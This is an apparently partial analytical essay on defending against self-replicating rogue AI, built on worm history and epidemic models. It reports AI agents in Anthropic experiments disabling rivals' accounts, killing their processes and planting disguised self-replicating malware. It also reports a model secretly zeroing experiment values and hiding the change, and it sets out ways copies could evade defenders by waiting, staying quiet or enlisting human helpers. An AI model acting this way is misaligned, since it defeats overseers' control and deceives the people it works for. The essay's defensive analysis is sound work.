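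He concludes more broadly that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan a joint response before a crisis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a more ambitious plan in which countries jointly build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activity. Countries that had agreed on one could each order their own network and cloud companies to act at the same time, which the United States could not arrange alone.

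## Counter-replicators and defensive agents

Besides an internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulses, Vermeer considers sending other AI programs against a rogue AI. Defensive programs differ in whether the owners of the machines have agreed to them and in whether they copy themselves. A resident agent stays on machines whose owners have agreed, like antivirus software or an AI agent that monitors a company's servers. A hunting agent enters other people's machines to remove or block a hostile program but doesn't copy itself, so defenders have to launch every entry from machines they already control. A counter-replicator enters other people's machines and spreads onward from them. It can grow exponentially without anyone's permission, which is its main attraction and the source of most objections to it.

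Resident software can use a worm's methods without spreading like one. *HP Writes Good Worm?* (Seltzer, 2004) described an HP tool that scans a network much as Code Red and Slammer did, looking for machines that are missing from the network's map or that break its security policy.

### From Reaper to BrickerBot

In 1971 Bob Thomas of the American firm BBN wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and displayed a taunt on each. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that left copies behind, and then wrote Reaper, which moved through the network and deleted Creeper. By most accounts Reaper succeeded, but its task was easy because few computers could run Creeper and nobody was trying to keep it running.

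Thirty years later, programmers tried the same idea on the open internet. In September 2001, someone using the name Herbert HexXer published Code Green, which was meant to repair machines that Code Red had infected. According to HITBSecNews' *Automatic patching* (2001), HexXer left users to assemble the code themselves and disclaimed responsibility for any damage. There is no good evidence that Code Green spread widely.

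The Welchia worm spread widely. It removed Blaster, a worm that began infecting Windows computers on 11 August 2003, and installed the patch for the flaw that Blaster exploited. Users of Slashdot (2003) were already discussing Welchia a week after Blaster appeared. But Welchia also opened a back door on each machine, and Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, doubt that its author meant well. They think the author included the patch to prevent double infection and to get rid of a competitor that made machines unstable.

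Welchia did more damage to networks than Blaster did. Blaster scanned for new victims slowly, whereas Welchia's faulty scanner flooded local networks with probes. According to Weaver and Ellis, Welchia, not Blaster, disrupted the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Welchia's traffic also interfered with Air Canada's check-in systems.

Later programs targeted malware on routers, cameras and other small devices. Wifatch, which a researcher noticed in 2014, entered tens of thousands of these devices, mostly through weak passwords. It deleted other malware, switched off the remote-login service and left a message asking the owner to change the password. It caused no widely reported damage. Wifatch is often mentioned alongside Mirai but appeared almost two years earlier, so it was first used against older botnets.

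Hajime, which appeared in October 2016, competed with Mirai. It used the same kind of default passwords to get into devices, then closed several of the network ports through which Mirai and its relatives spread. Estimates of its size in 2017 ranged from tens of thousands of devices to about 300,000. Researchers found no attack tools in it, but whoever controlled Hajime could have added some at any time.

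Hajime existed only in a device's memory, so a restart removed it and reopened the ports it had closed. Either program could then infect the device, depending on which reached it first. If Hajime had three times as many copies scanning as Mirai, and every copy scanned at the same speed, Hajime would have a three in four chance of reaching the device first.

BrickerBot (2017) was a hunting agent, because it attacked from a limited set of machines and didn't copy itself onto its targets. It logged in to poorly secured devices, overwrote their storage and cut their connections, which made them useless to both Mirai and their owners. Its anonymous author claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, an unconfirmed figure, and took credit for an outage in India in which tens of thousands of modems failed. BrickerBot was in effect preemptive culling that wasn't confined to a ring around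 infected devices.

### What happened to the targets

Apart from Reaper, none of these programs is known to have caused a lasting fall in its target's numbers. Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but owners were installing the same patch in the same weeks, so nobody can say how much of the decline Welchia caused. A year later, network monitors were still recording machines infected with Blaster.

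Mirai has lasted much longer. *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* (Kumari, October 2026) quotes Jaydeep Singh of the security firm Kaspersky as saying that Mirai variants still make up most of the threats to connected devices that the company sees. Mirai might have been more common without Hajime and BrickerBot. But removing copies did not get rid of it permanently, because Mirai's authors had published its code and manufacturers kept selling devices with the same weaknesses.

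Code Red II exploited the same flaw as the earlier Code Red worm and displaced it from many machines, although its author had not designed it as a defence. After Code Red II stopped spreading in October 2001, as its author had programmed it to, the original Code Red came back. A counter-replicator that leaves the underlying weakness unfixed may likewise suppress its target only while it keeps running.

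### The race from a late start

A counter-replicator released after an outbreak begins has to grow faster than its target to catch up. Suppose a rogue population starts from one copy and doubles every 12 hours. Five days later it has doubled ten times, to 1,024 copies, and defenders release one copy of a program that doubles every 4 hours. The defensive program gains two doublings on the rogue population every 12 hours, so it catches up after 60 hours, when each side has 2¹⁵ copies, or about 33,000.

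In general, if the delay is D, the rogue population's doubling time is A and the defensive program's is B, then

time to draw level = D × B / (A − B)

copies on each side at that point = 2^(D/(A − B))

A − B is eight hours, so every eight hours of added delay doubles the number of copies each side has when the defensive program catches up. If B equals A, it never catches up. Starting with more copies can make up for some of the delay. With 32 initial copies instead of one, the defensive program would catch up after 30 hours, when each side would have about 5,800 copies. *Encounter-based worms* (2007), which models worms that pass between devices when they meet, calls the two sides predator and prey and uses the same two variables, the delay and the starting ratio.

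Defenders must also produce the program quickly. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a method for turning a captured worm into an anti-worm that disinfects the machines the original infected. In simulations with Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, they found that the method could be effective, though with important limitations. Because a converted worm uses the same attack as the original, it can reach the same machines but may not spread any faster.

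Weaver and Ellis simulated a race between two equally fast worms among 300,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine probed 200 internet addresses a second, which gives a doubling time of about 50 seconds. They released the defensive worm after roughly four minutes, when the hostile one had infected 30 machines. In the median of 100 runs, it protected less than 3% of the machines. That is close to the expected share of one in 31, because two equally fast worms keep their initial ratio of 30 to 1 until no uninfected machines remain. A defensive worm released later had a negligible effect. Even one released at the same moment as the hostile worm would save only half of the machines.

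Weaver and Ellis argue that defenders can't rely on being faster, because attackers can adopt any technique that speeds up a defensive worm. This argument is weaker against weight replicators slowed by large model files, because a program that only deletes those files can be tiny. An API-dependent replicator doesn't carry model files, so a race against one would be closer to the simulation.

### Blocking hosts and cleaning them

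A counter-replicator does not end the outbreak just by catching up with the rogue AI. What happens next depends on whether the counter-replicator can only occupy free hosts, which blocks the rogue AI from using them, or can also remove copies from infected hosts.

Suppose there are a million suitable hosts and nothing else removes any copies. If the rogue population grows by a factor f after the counter-replicator's release, the counter-replicator grows by f³, because it doubles three times as often. With a five-day delay, the free hosts run out when

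1,024f + f³ = 1,000,000

This gives an f of about 97, so the rogue AI ends up with about 99,000 hosts. The result changes rapidly with the delay:

| Delay before release | Time to draw level | Copies on each side at that point | Final rogue share of a million hosts, with blocking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 8 | 0.04% |
| 3 days | 36 hours | 512 | 0.6% |
| 5 days | 60 hours | 33,000 | 10% |
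| 7 days | 84 hours | 2.1 million | 86% |

The two middle columns assume unlimited hosts. With only a million, a counter-replicator released after seven days never draws level.

Cleaning produces a much better outcome. If the counter-replicator in the five-day case takes over infected hosts as easily as free ones, the rogue population peaks at about 46,000 copies three days after the release and falls below one copy after about six days.

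But cleaning requires a way into hosts that the rogue AI already controls. Weaver and Ellis point out that attackers routinely close the weakness they used, because they don't want to lose a valuable machine to a rival. Some worms shut others out as a side effect. Slammer, for example, tied up the vulnerable program so that it no longer accepted connections. If a rogue AI locks its hosts, a counter-replicator can therefore often only protect the hosts that the AI hasn't yet taken.

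Blocking can still end an outbreak if owners clean the infected hosts by other means. Once no free hosts are left, R is zero. If a host stays infected for ten days on average and can't catch the rogue AI again, 99,000 copies would dwindle to one in about 115 days. The blocks would have to last that long, but Hajime's were lost when a device restarted.

### Racing with patches

Defenders can also send patches to machines whose owners have agreed to receive them. *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) models a network in which servers pass on alerts about a new worm, filter its traffic and distribute patches to the machines they look after. The alerts are self-certifying, which means a recipient can check the evidence without trusting the sender.

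Vojnovic and Ganesh found that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate. To see why, let b be the number of new infections per hour that one infected machine causes when all the others are uninfected and unpatched, and let m be the share of unpatched machines that receive the patch each hour. The unpatched share falls as e^(−mt), and the infection's growth rate falls with it, from b towards zero. Integrating the growth rate over the whole outbreak gives b/m, so the number of infections grows by a factor of at most e^(b/m).

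For a population that initially doubles every 12 hours, this factor is 2 raised to the power of the average patching time divided by 12 hours. Infections can grow at most fourfold after patching begins if a patch takes a day on average to reach a machine, but a thousandfold if it takes five days. In the worked example, patching that started on the fifth day and took a day on average would hold the rogue population to about 4,100 copies, compared with the 33,000 at which the counter-replicator equals it in number. This assumes a perfect patch that every suitable host can receive.

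The patching rate needed to keep infections below a given number grows only logarithmically with the number of servers that pass on alerts, so the system can cover a large network. Vojnovic and Ganesh considered automatic patching feasible if worms' scanning rate is limited. Their later paper, *On the race of worms, alerts, and patches* (2008), accounts for delays in detecting a worm and producing the patch, and finds that even worms that choose targets at random require very fast patching. By the formula above, limiting Slammer to thousandfold growth would have required an average patching time of about 85 seconds.

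Weaver and Ellis argue that patch management can be faster than any worm, because the software already has the addresses of the machines it manages and can send the same data to all of them at once. But it reaches only machines where somebody has installed it. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* models another approach, in which machines that have a patch help distribute it to others, so patches can spread exponentially without anyone breaking into a computer.

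Patch management and counter-replicators share a weakness, because an attacker who controls a machine can disable its defensive software. Many cheap devices also can't be patched. Counter-replicators look most useful on these devices, which Wifatch, Hajime and BrickerBot all targeted.

### A vaccine that spreads

The oral polio vaccine is one counter-replicator that medicine has used on a huge scale. It contains live but weakened poliovirus, which multiplies in a child's gut. The child then sheds the virus for weeks, so it can infect other people and give some of them immunity without a dose. The vaccine is cheap and easy to give, and it did much to reduce polio from an estimated 350,000 cases in 1988 to a few hundred a year.

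The weakened virus can also become dangerous again. It paralyses about one child for every 2.7 million first doses. Where few people are immune, it can circulate for a year or more and mutate until it spreads and paralyses much like the wild virus. These vaccine-derived viruses paralysed more than 1,000 people in 2020 and roughly 300 in 2024, when wild poliovirus paralysed 99.

Virus descended from the oral polio vaccine can keep circulating after the wild virus is gone. Wild type 2 poliovirus, one of three types, was last detected in 1999, and health authorities removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine in 2016. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 continued, partly because children born after the change had no gut immunity to it. A redesigned type 2 vaccine, in use since 2021, is much less likely to revert, though it has still started some outbreaks. The injected vaccine contains only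 killed virus, so it can't revert or spread to other people. It is also less effective at stopping infection in the gut.

Ordinary software does not mutate as viruses do, because computers can check that each copy is exact. Reversion is a more serious concern for an AI program that rewrites its own code or passes on instructions in its own words, as the OpenClaw agents did with the worm's text. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of being a harmful variant, a counter-replicator that copied itself to a million hosts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Someone could also capture a copy and alter it deliberately.

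A built-in end date would reduce the danger. Welchia, for example, was programmed to delete itself in 2004. But end dates depend on correct clocks. Code Red revived after its programmed pauses partly because some infected machines had the wrong date and kept spreading it.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In October 2026, Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, responded to Anthropic's experiments with TV boxes by suggesting that worms could also serve defence. His comments appeared in coverage by The Guardian, which The Free Press Journal's *What Are Self-Replicating AI Worms?* draws on. He considered it settled that AI worms are plausible and thought the better question was how to use and counter them. Inglis did not propose a design, but Vermeer's RAND report had outlined two in 2025.

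Vermeer calls one proposed counter-replicator digital vermin, an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. The vermin would spread to the machines a rogue AI uses and tie up their computing power with useless calculations, much as some malware hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. If the vermin took half the computing power on every host, and the rogue AI's attempts to spread slowed in proportion, an R of 1.6 would fall to 0.8. The vermin would also slow down the owners' programs.

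Digital vermin would have to break into new systems and modify themselves well enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional. Stopping the rogue AI might matter more than removing the vermin afterwards, and the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Without a kill switch, the vermin could become a permanent infestation, because their makers would have designed them to be hard to remove.

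Vermeer's other design, hunter/killer AI, is a counter-replicator that would spread in search of rogue copies and delete them. It would need to be capable enough to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it may not be possible to meet both requirements. Restrictions that keep it under control could make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. However, its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on machines whose owners were trying to remove it.

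That advantage doesn't depend on self-replication. Suppose defenders in the worked example release 100 hunting agents on the fifth day, run them from their own data centre, and each agent clears one infected host an hour. The rogue population grows by about 5.8% an hour, which is 59 copies an hour when there are 1,024. The agents remove 100 an hour, so they clear the whole population in about 16 hours, while the counter-replicator takes 60 hours to catch up with the rogue population.

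The hunting agents win so easily in the example because they are given the location of every copy. If only one host in a thousand is infected and the agents have to search at random, they will spend nearly all their time on clean machines and lose. A counter-replicator doesn't need tracing because it eventually enters every host it can reach. Tracing and network records could therefore remove much of the need for a counter-replicator.

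Vermeer considers defensive AI more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or an internet shutdown, but still highly speculative. Both designs assume that the defensive program can break into systems the rogue AI controls. He thinks this is reasonable if the rogue AI hasn't made its hosts immune, because the rogue AI would already have similar hacking abilities. That condition is doubtful because attackers usually close the weakness they exploited.

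### Mistaking other agents for enemies

A defensive agent also has to recognise the agents it is meant to stop. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), researchers gave three instances of the same Claude model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. None of the agents initially knew about the others. The researchers observed each trial for four hours and ran 120 trials for each of several models.

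The agents quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this malware as self-replicating but does not report how far it spread. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one of its kill scripts a random name and made it look like a system health monitor. A defensive agent that found this script might mistake it for a legitimate tool, or learn to distrust real health monitors.

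Outcomes varied widely between models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed this. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5's record is encouraging, but its agents could talk to one another and none of them was hostile. Defensive agents from two companies might reach a similar truce if they met on one machine, but a rogue AI could offer a truce to gain time.

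Using many copies of one model would not average out mistakes of judgement. Anthropic found that agents running the same model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new code branch the same name. If one copy of a counter-replicator wrongly concluded that a hospital's AI system was rogue, other copies would probably reach the same conclusion at other hospitals.

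Rogue copies may also look very similar to legitimate software. A company that runs an open-weight Qwen model has the same weights on its server as a rogue copy of Qwen. A counter-replicator with the same error rate as the test in the earlier server search would delete the legitimate programs it misidentified, with no analyst to check each case first. A false alarm could also trigger the release of a counter-replicator when no rogue AI is spreading. Weaver and Ellis reported that the best worm detectors of their time raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. They warned that releasing a prepared defensive worm in response to one could be catastrophic.

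### Consent, law and speed

In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier agreed that patching was in a terrible state and that a worm could fix many machines without anyone having to persuade their owners. He objected to such a worm because it would force changes on people who had not agreed to them. An owner may have good reasons to postpone a patch. Weaver and Ellis give the example of a critical system that keeps working while infected but has to restart after being patched, so patching it could do more harm than the infection.

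Breaking into someone else's computer is a serious crime in most countries, whatever the intention. A government could authorise a defensive worm within its own borders, much as courts have approved removing malware from private machines, but the worm might spread abroad. Weaver and Ellis warn that a country that suffered enough damage could treat this as an act of war. Hunting agents are easier to keep within the law because their operators choose each target and can stop at any time.

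Restricting a counter-replicator to approved targets is difficult. One proposal was to give defensive worms a map of the networks they were allowed to move through. Weaver and Ellis point out that such a worm could travel on a laptop to another company's network that uses the same range of private addresses, and continue spreading there. Each copy of a self-replicating program also carries any targeting error onward, whereas a wrong entry in an ordinary scanner's target list affects only the machines that entry covers.

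The main argument for accepting these risks is speed, but it applies to a limited range of outbreaks. A defensive program would arrive too late in an outbreak as fast as Slammer, while a slow outbreak leaves time for patches, tracing and legal approval. Scripps News reports that an AI worm on cheap household devices would probably double over days, which would also give internet providers time to block its traffic. A counter-replicator would have a clear advantage only if the outbreak spread at an intermediate speed on machines that nobody can patch, and defenders had built and tested the program beforehand.

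## Replicators that adapt to the response

Most of the calculations so far treat the behavior of a rogue population as fixed. Defenders patch, trace and close accounts, while the copies keep making the same number of attempts with the same chance of success. This is often a fair approximation for a disease, because a virus changes only through random copying errors and can't foresee a vaccine. But AI copies might be able to work out what defenders will do next, and a model built for diseases could then fail when defenders most need it. This is probably the most serious objection to borrowing from epidemiology.

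Populations can adapt blindly or deliberately. Blind adaptation requires no intelligence, because copies differ slightly and those that spread better become more common. In deliberate adaptation, a copy has some idea of how the defenders operate and chooses its actions accordingly. The objection concerns deliberate adaptation, but blind adaptation alone is enough to make some forecasts wrong.

### Escape before extinction

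A population with an R below 1 dies out only if R stays below 1. In 2003 Rustom Antia and colleagues showed how a pathogen that spreads poorly can escape extinction by evolving soon enough. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* simulates the process. A person catches an animal virus and usually infects nobody else. Occasionally the virus reaches a few more people, and it may mutate along the way into a form that spreads better. If it dies out first, the process begins again with the next person who catches the animal virus.

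Suppose that a rogue AI has an R of 0.8, so one escaped copy leads to four further copies on average before its line ends. Suppose also that each copying has a 1% chance of producing a variant with an R of 2. A line that starts from one such variant survives about 80% of the time, if all its copies have equal prospects. The chance that one escaped copy leads to a lasting population is then about 4 × 0.01 × 0.8, or 3%. If 30 copies escape separately, the chance that at least one leads to a lasting population is about 60%.

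The risk depends heavily on how far below 1 the original R is:

| Original R | Further copies per introduction | Introductions that escape | Chance of at least one escape in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.9% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.3% | 80% |

With these variants, an R of 0.9 is almost seven times as dangerous per introduction as an R of 0.5, although the two would be equally safe in the end if copies never changed.

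A lower R also means that a variant has to improve more to keep spreading, by a factor of at least 1/R. The minimum improvement is 25% at an R of 0.8 and fourfold at 0.25. A fourfold improvement is possible in principle. *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* simulated a disease with an R0 of 0.25 that had almost disappeared when a variant improved more than fourfold and the epidemic came back. But the mutation rate in that simulation was 100 times as high as in the paper's ordinary pandemic scenario.

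Escape is much rarer if it requires two changes. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* includes an intermediate strain that spreads better than the first but still can't sustain itself. If the intermediate variant in the example has an R of 0.9, and each change has a 1% chance of occurring per copying, about one introduction in 500 escapes. If the first change on its own lowers R to 0.2, the figure is one in 13,000. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, found that the riskiest route depends on how well the pathogen spreads to begin with.

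Escape is also possible when control measures push an established disease below the threshold, according to *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution*. Far more copies are then available to change. If 1,000 copies are running when defenders bring R down to 0.8, about 4,000 more will start before the population dies out. If one copying in 10,000 produces the variant with an R of 2, the chance of escape is about 27%. With ten copies at the start, it would be 0.3%. The same argument applies to live vaccines designed to spread weakly, so a counter-replicator with an R below 1 isn't guaranteed to fade away either.

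### What can vary

Without variants there is no escape. For an ordinary worm, which computers copy exactly, the 1% in the example would be close to zero.

Agents such as OpenClaw are better candidates for evolution. Each one can edit the text files that define it. A random change to a program usually breaks it, but an agent with a reworded instruction file will usually still run. Agents can also copy passages from each other's files, so a useful change in one lineage can pass to another.

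Most changes won't be useful, though. The OpenClaw worm became vaguer as agents retold it, and its chains of transmission soon ended. Even researchers who try to breed better agents often fail. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Ren (2026) examined seven methods that generate new prompts, skills or memories and keep whichever score higher in tests. Some changes helped, but the scores were so noisy that the methods picked them out no better than chance, and errors accumulated.

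A rogue population has no test scores to guide selection, and a copy's number of offspring is a noisy measure of how well it replicates. A variant with an R of 1.1 would eventually outgrow one with an R of 1, but its line has an 82% chance of dying out first. Blind adaptation in a small population is therefore likely to be slow unless the improvements are large.

Model weights are harder to vary than text. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, note that a replicator could download its weights again from a public site instead of bringing them with it. Each new copy would then start from the original file. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an unreviewed experiment in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems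 from 57.2% to 63.8%, but three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The model was guided by practice answers that had been graded. A rogue copy trying to become harder to detect would have no comparable feedback, since a single failed test might lead to its being found and shut down.

A capable parent might still improve a weaker offspring. According to The Rio Times, MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the smaller model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

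The response also affects which variants do well. *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, by the theoretical biologist alexwasburne, cites the ecologist David Tilman's rule that when species compete for one scarce resource, the species that can reproduce on the least of it wins. The essay uses the rule to predict that small, specialised AI tools will win customers, but the rule should also hold for rogue copies that compete for hosts. If defenders close off large GPUs, the variants that remain will be those that can run on less powerful hardware.

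Replicators that adapt to the response need not have a higher R. Kao (2006), in *Evolution of pathogens towards low R0 in heterogeneous populations*, modelled a pathogen that gains by exploiting people with many contacts but uses up the uninfected people around it faster. In this model, pathogens can evolve towards a lower R0 even if that leads to their extinction. It would be unwise to count on this with rogue AI, but it does mean that evolution does not always increase the danger.

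### Notes from earlier copies

Copies can also improve without a lucky variant if each one passes on what it has learned. Anthropic tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on some consumer hardware. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, each new instance read notes left by earlier ones, and the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The article compares this to Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life.

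The gain of 39 percentage points is much larger than the few points that typically separate the methods Ren compared, and it came quickly. To see how it could affect an outbreak, suppose that R is proportional to the success rate, starts at 0.6 and rises by the same proportion in each generation, reaching 1.12 in the fifth. Most lines would die out before then, but about 5% would survive indefinitely, whereas none would without the notes.

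If the notes outlast the copies that wrote them, later introductions build on them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already shared a message board. A new copy that found five generations of notes there would start with an R of 1.12, and its line would have about a 20% chance of surviving. If responders remove every running copy but leave the notes, the next outbreak can therefore start more easily.

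This kind of learning has a limit, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Raising the rate from 45% can multiply R by 2.2 at most, so a line that starts with an R below 0.45 would also have to find more targets or survive longer to reach an R of 1. Notes can also go out of date, and advice about a weakness is useless once owners have fixed it. The test measured learning at a task, but a population under attack would have to learn while its tasks kept changing.

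### Copies that plan

Notes record what has worked before. A copy that plans can prepare for something that hasn't happened yet. It might wait for a search to end, keep its activity within normal levels, use different methods on different hosts, or persuade people to help it. Several numbers that epidemic models treat as constants then depend on what the defenders do:

| Quantity | How planning copies could change it |
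|---|---|
| Contacts per day | Stop making attempts while defenders are watching |
| Success per contact | Choose easier targets, or change methods after a patch |
| Days until removal | Avoid whatever triggers alarms |
| Hidden share of transmission | Postpone noticeable activity until after spreading |
| Generation time | Wait for months, then spread within hours |

Waiting is the hardest of these for defenders to allow for. Suppose that 1,000 copies stop spreading for 60 days while defenders remove 2% of those remaining each day. The population halves about every five weeks, and anyone who measures R during that time will correctly get zero. But the copies chose to stop spreading and can choose to start again. If the roughly 300 left after 60 days begin to spread with an R of 3, a forecast of extinction based on the earlier measurement will be wrong.

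Human helpers can overcome limits that appear when an AI is tested alone. In 2025, UK AISI found that models struggled to pass identity checks at companies that rent out computers. A willing person with a passport could open the account for the model, and UK AISI noted that human assistance might be enough to make replication possible.

Anthropic's researchers don't claim to know which form replication would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes three possibilities they raise: a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful model that breaks into data centres quickly, and a model that cheats people out of computing credits. A population of AIs that can plan might switch from one form to another, and an R measured for the slow form would not predict the R of the fast one.

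Some evidence suggests that current models can conceal what they do. In a case study by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI laboratory and secretly replaced some of the values the experiment depended on with zeros. It let the run appear successful and admitted the change only under direct questioning. Several other models interfered without permission but disclosed it. Hiding one change is much easier than evading a search for weeks, so this falls well short of the behaviour in the table. The Toronto worm, which Clark (2026) presented in *Import AI 467* as a self-sustaining AI virus, adapted its attacks to each machine, but it faced no defenders who adapted in return.

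Outside experts disagree about how much to infer from such results. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver worried about a worm that could improvise ways to take over devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the scenario but warned against treating it as a prediction. Martin is right that running a small model on cheap, slow televisions is no emergency, but that doesn't address Li's concern about improvisation.

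### What planning can't avoid

Every copy needs hardware to run on, and planning well currently takes a large model. GLM-5.2, which directed replication across Anthropic's test network, needs at least 13 H100s at full size. Those would cost roughly $800 to $1,250 a day at the prices Air and colleagues paid. The smaller models that failed in the same test could ask a larger one for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that they couldn't make meaningful use of this option.

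So the copies that would be best at evading defenders can run on the fewest machines. A copy could avoid the hardware problem by renting access to a model from a provider, but the provider can then read its plans. The hardware limit will offer less protection if small models improve as fast as Anthropic expects.

Hiding also slows growth. A copy that makes ten attempts a day to replicate, succeeds in 2% of them and survives for ten days on average has an R of 2, and the population doubles about every seven days. If it cuts back to one attempt a day to avoid notice, it has to survive for an average of 100 days to keep the same R. The population then doubles every 69 days, and growing a thousandfold takes almost two years instead of ten weeks. During that time, owners replace machines and install patches, often without knowing that a copy is there. A cautious population is harder to find, but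 it is a smaller problem for as long as it stays cautious.

Identical copies of a rogue AI share the same weaknesses. Defenders who capture one copy can run it in isolation and learn how it responds to a decoy or a blocked account. Much of what they learn will apply to the other copies, since agents that run the same model tend to make the same choices. Copies could protect themselves by becoming more varied, but they would then find it harder to predict and trust one another.

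Rogue copies may not cooperate, as the fights between identical Claude agents showed. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real deployments. Copies that compete for the same stolen accounts could have similar conflicts. Relying on this would be unwise, because many of the trials with newer models ended in a truce.

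Defenders could also plant false notes for new copies to find. A copy that trusts notes from its predecessors cannot easily tell whether a defender wrote them. Defenders could therefore steer new copies towards monitored machines or convince them that a working method has failed. Copies could guard against this by signing their notes with a secret key, but a defender who captured a copy might also obtain the key.

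Finally, defenders also learn. In the example with inherited notes, R rises by about 17% per generation, so defenders must cut it by about 14% per generation to cancel the gain. A competent security team might manage that for a while if a generation lasts a week, but only automatic defences could if it lasts 50 minutes. However, defenders can share a discovery openly with every company, while they might intercept any message between copies.

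### Which results survive

Every new copy needs a host, however clever the copies are, so the basic accounting of gains and losses still applies. If copies together earn $1 million a day and each has to rent hosts for $120 a day, they can keep at most about 8,300 running. They can exceed this limit only by earning more, stealing hosts or using a cheaper model, and defenders can look for each of those.

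The epidemic threshold also still applies to replicators that adapt. The population heads for extinction if R stays below 1 for all future copies and variants. Last month's measurement of R can't establish that it will stay below 1, and neither can a series of failed outbreaks if the copies learned from them.

Forecasts that assume fixed rates are much less reliable when a replicator adapts to the response. These include doubling times projected months ahead, predicted dates for eliminating the last copy, and estimates of the share of hosts that need a patch. They can still be useful over a few generations if defenders keep measuring and treat a sudden fall in activity as ambiguous.

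To plan further ahead, defenders need to know how fast the copies could spread if they tried. Laboratories could estimate this by instructing a captured copy, or a similar model, to spread as fast as it can through an isolated network with realistic defences. If it reaches an R of 3 there, the response must be able to stop two thirds of new copies, even if the R measured outside the laboratory is only 0.5.

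## Eradication, elimination or permanent presence

A rogue population will shrink if the response can hold R below 1 even when the copies try their hardest to spread. This doesn't settle whether defenders can ever stop responding. Public health has precise terms for the possible goals. *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) sets out definitions that an international workshop had discussed a year earlier.

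| Goal | Definition | Example | Equivalent for rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Continuing effort keeps a disease at a locally acceptable level | Diarrhoeal diseases | Copies keep spreading, at a level people tolerate |
| Elimination | No new cases in a defined area, with continuing measures | Measles, polio | No spread within one company, network or country |
| Eradication | Permanently no new infections anywhere, so measures can stop | Smallpox | No running copies anywhere, and no need to guard against more |
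| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | None | No running copies and no files from which to start one |

Dowdle also separates eliminating an infection from eliminating the disease it causes. A country can prevent every case of tetanus in newborns while the bacterium stays in its soil. Similarly, defenders could stop all the harm that rogue copies do without removing every copy.

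Smallpox shows the difference between eradication and extinction. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A year later, a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still officially hold the virus. In 2014, workers near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storeroom, and some contained live virus. Destroying every vial would no longer ensure that smallpox stayed extinct, because Canadian researchers have built horsepox, a close relative, from DNA fragments they ordered by mail. Nearly all countries have nevertheless stopped routine vaccination, because the known stocks are few and well guarded.

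A stored weight file does not count as a copy, so a world with many stored files but no running copies would resemble the world after smallpox, where the virus remains only in laboratory stocks. However, anyone can download an open-weight model from a public website. The number of running copies would stay at zero only while defenders kept patching and monitoring, whereas eradication means that such measures can stop. For replicators built on public models, the best realistic goal is therefore worldwide elimination, maintained by continuing those measures.

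Regions are harder to define for computers than for diseases. In proposals published by the CDC, a group at a 1998 conference wanted to replace the term "elimination" with "regional eradication", which would let a region drop its measures once there was no risk of importing the disease. A company connected to the internet is never free of that kind of risk, so "elimination" suits it better.

### What makes a disease eradicable

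In 1993 a task force reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six eradicable, according to Dowdle. Smallpox is still the only human disease to have been eradicated. The accepted technical criteria for eradication are an effective intervention, a practical and accurate test, and no reservoir outside humans. *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) gives influenza, which also infects animals, and tetanus, whose bacteria live in the environment, as examples of diseases that fail the last criterion. An eradication campaign also needs money and political cooperation.

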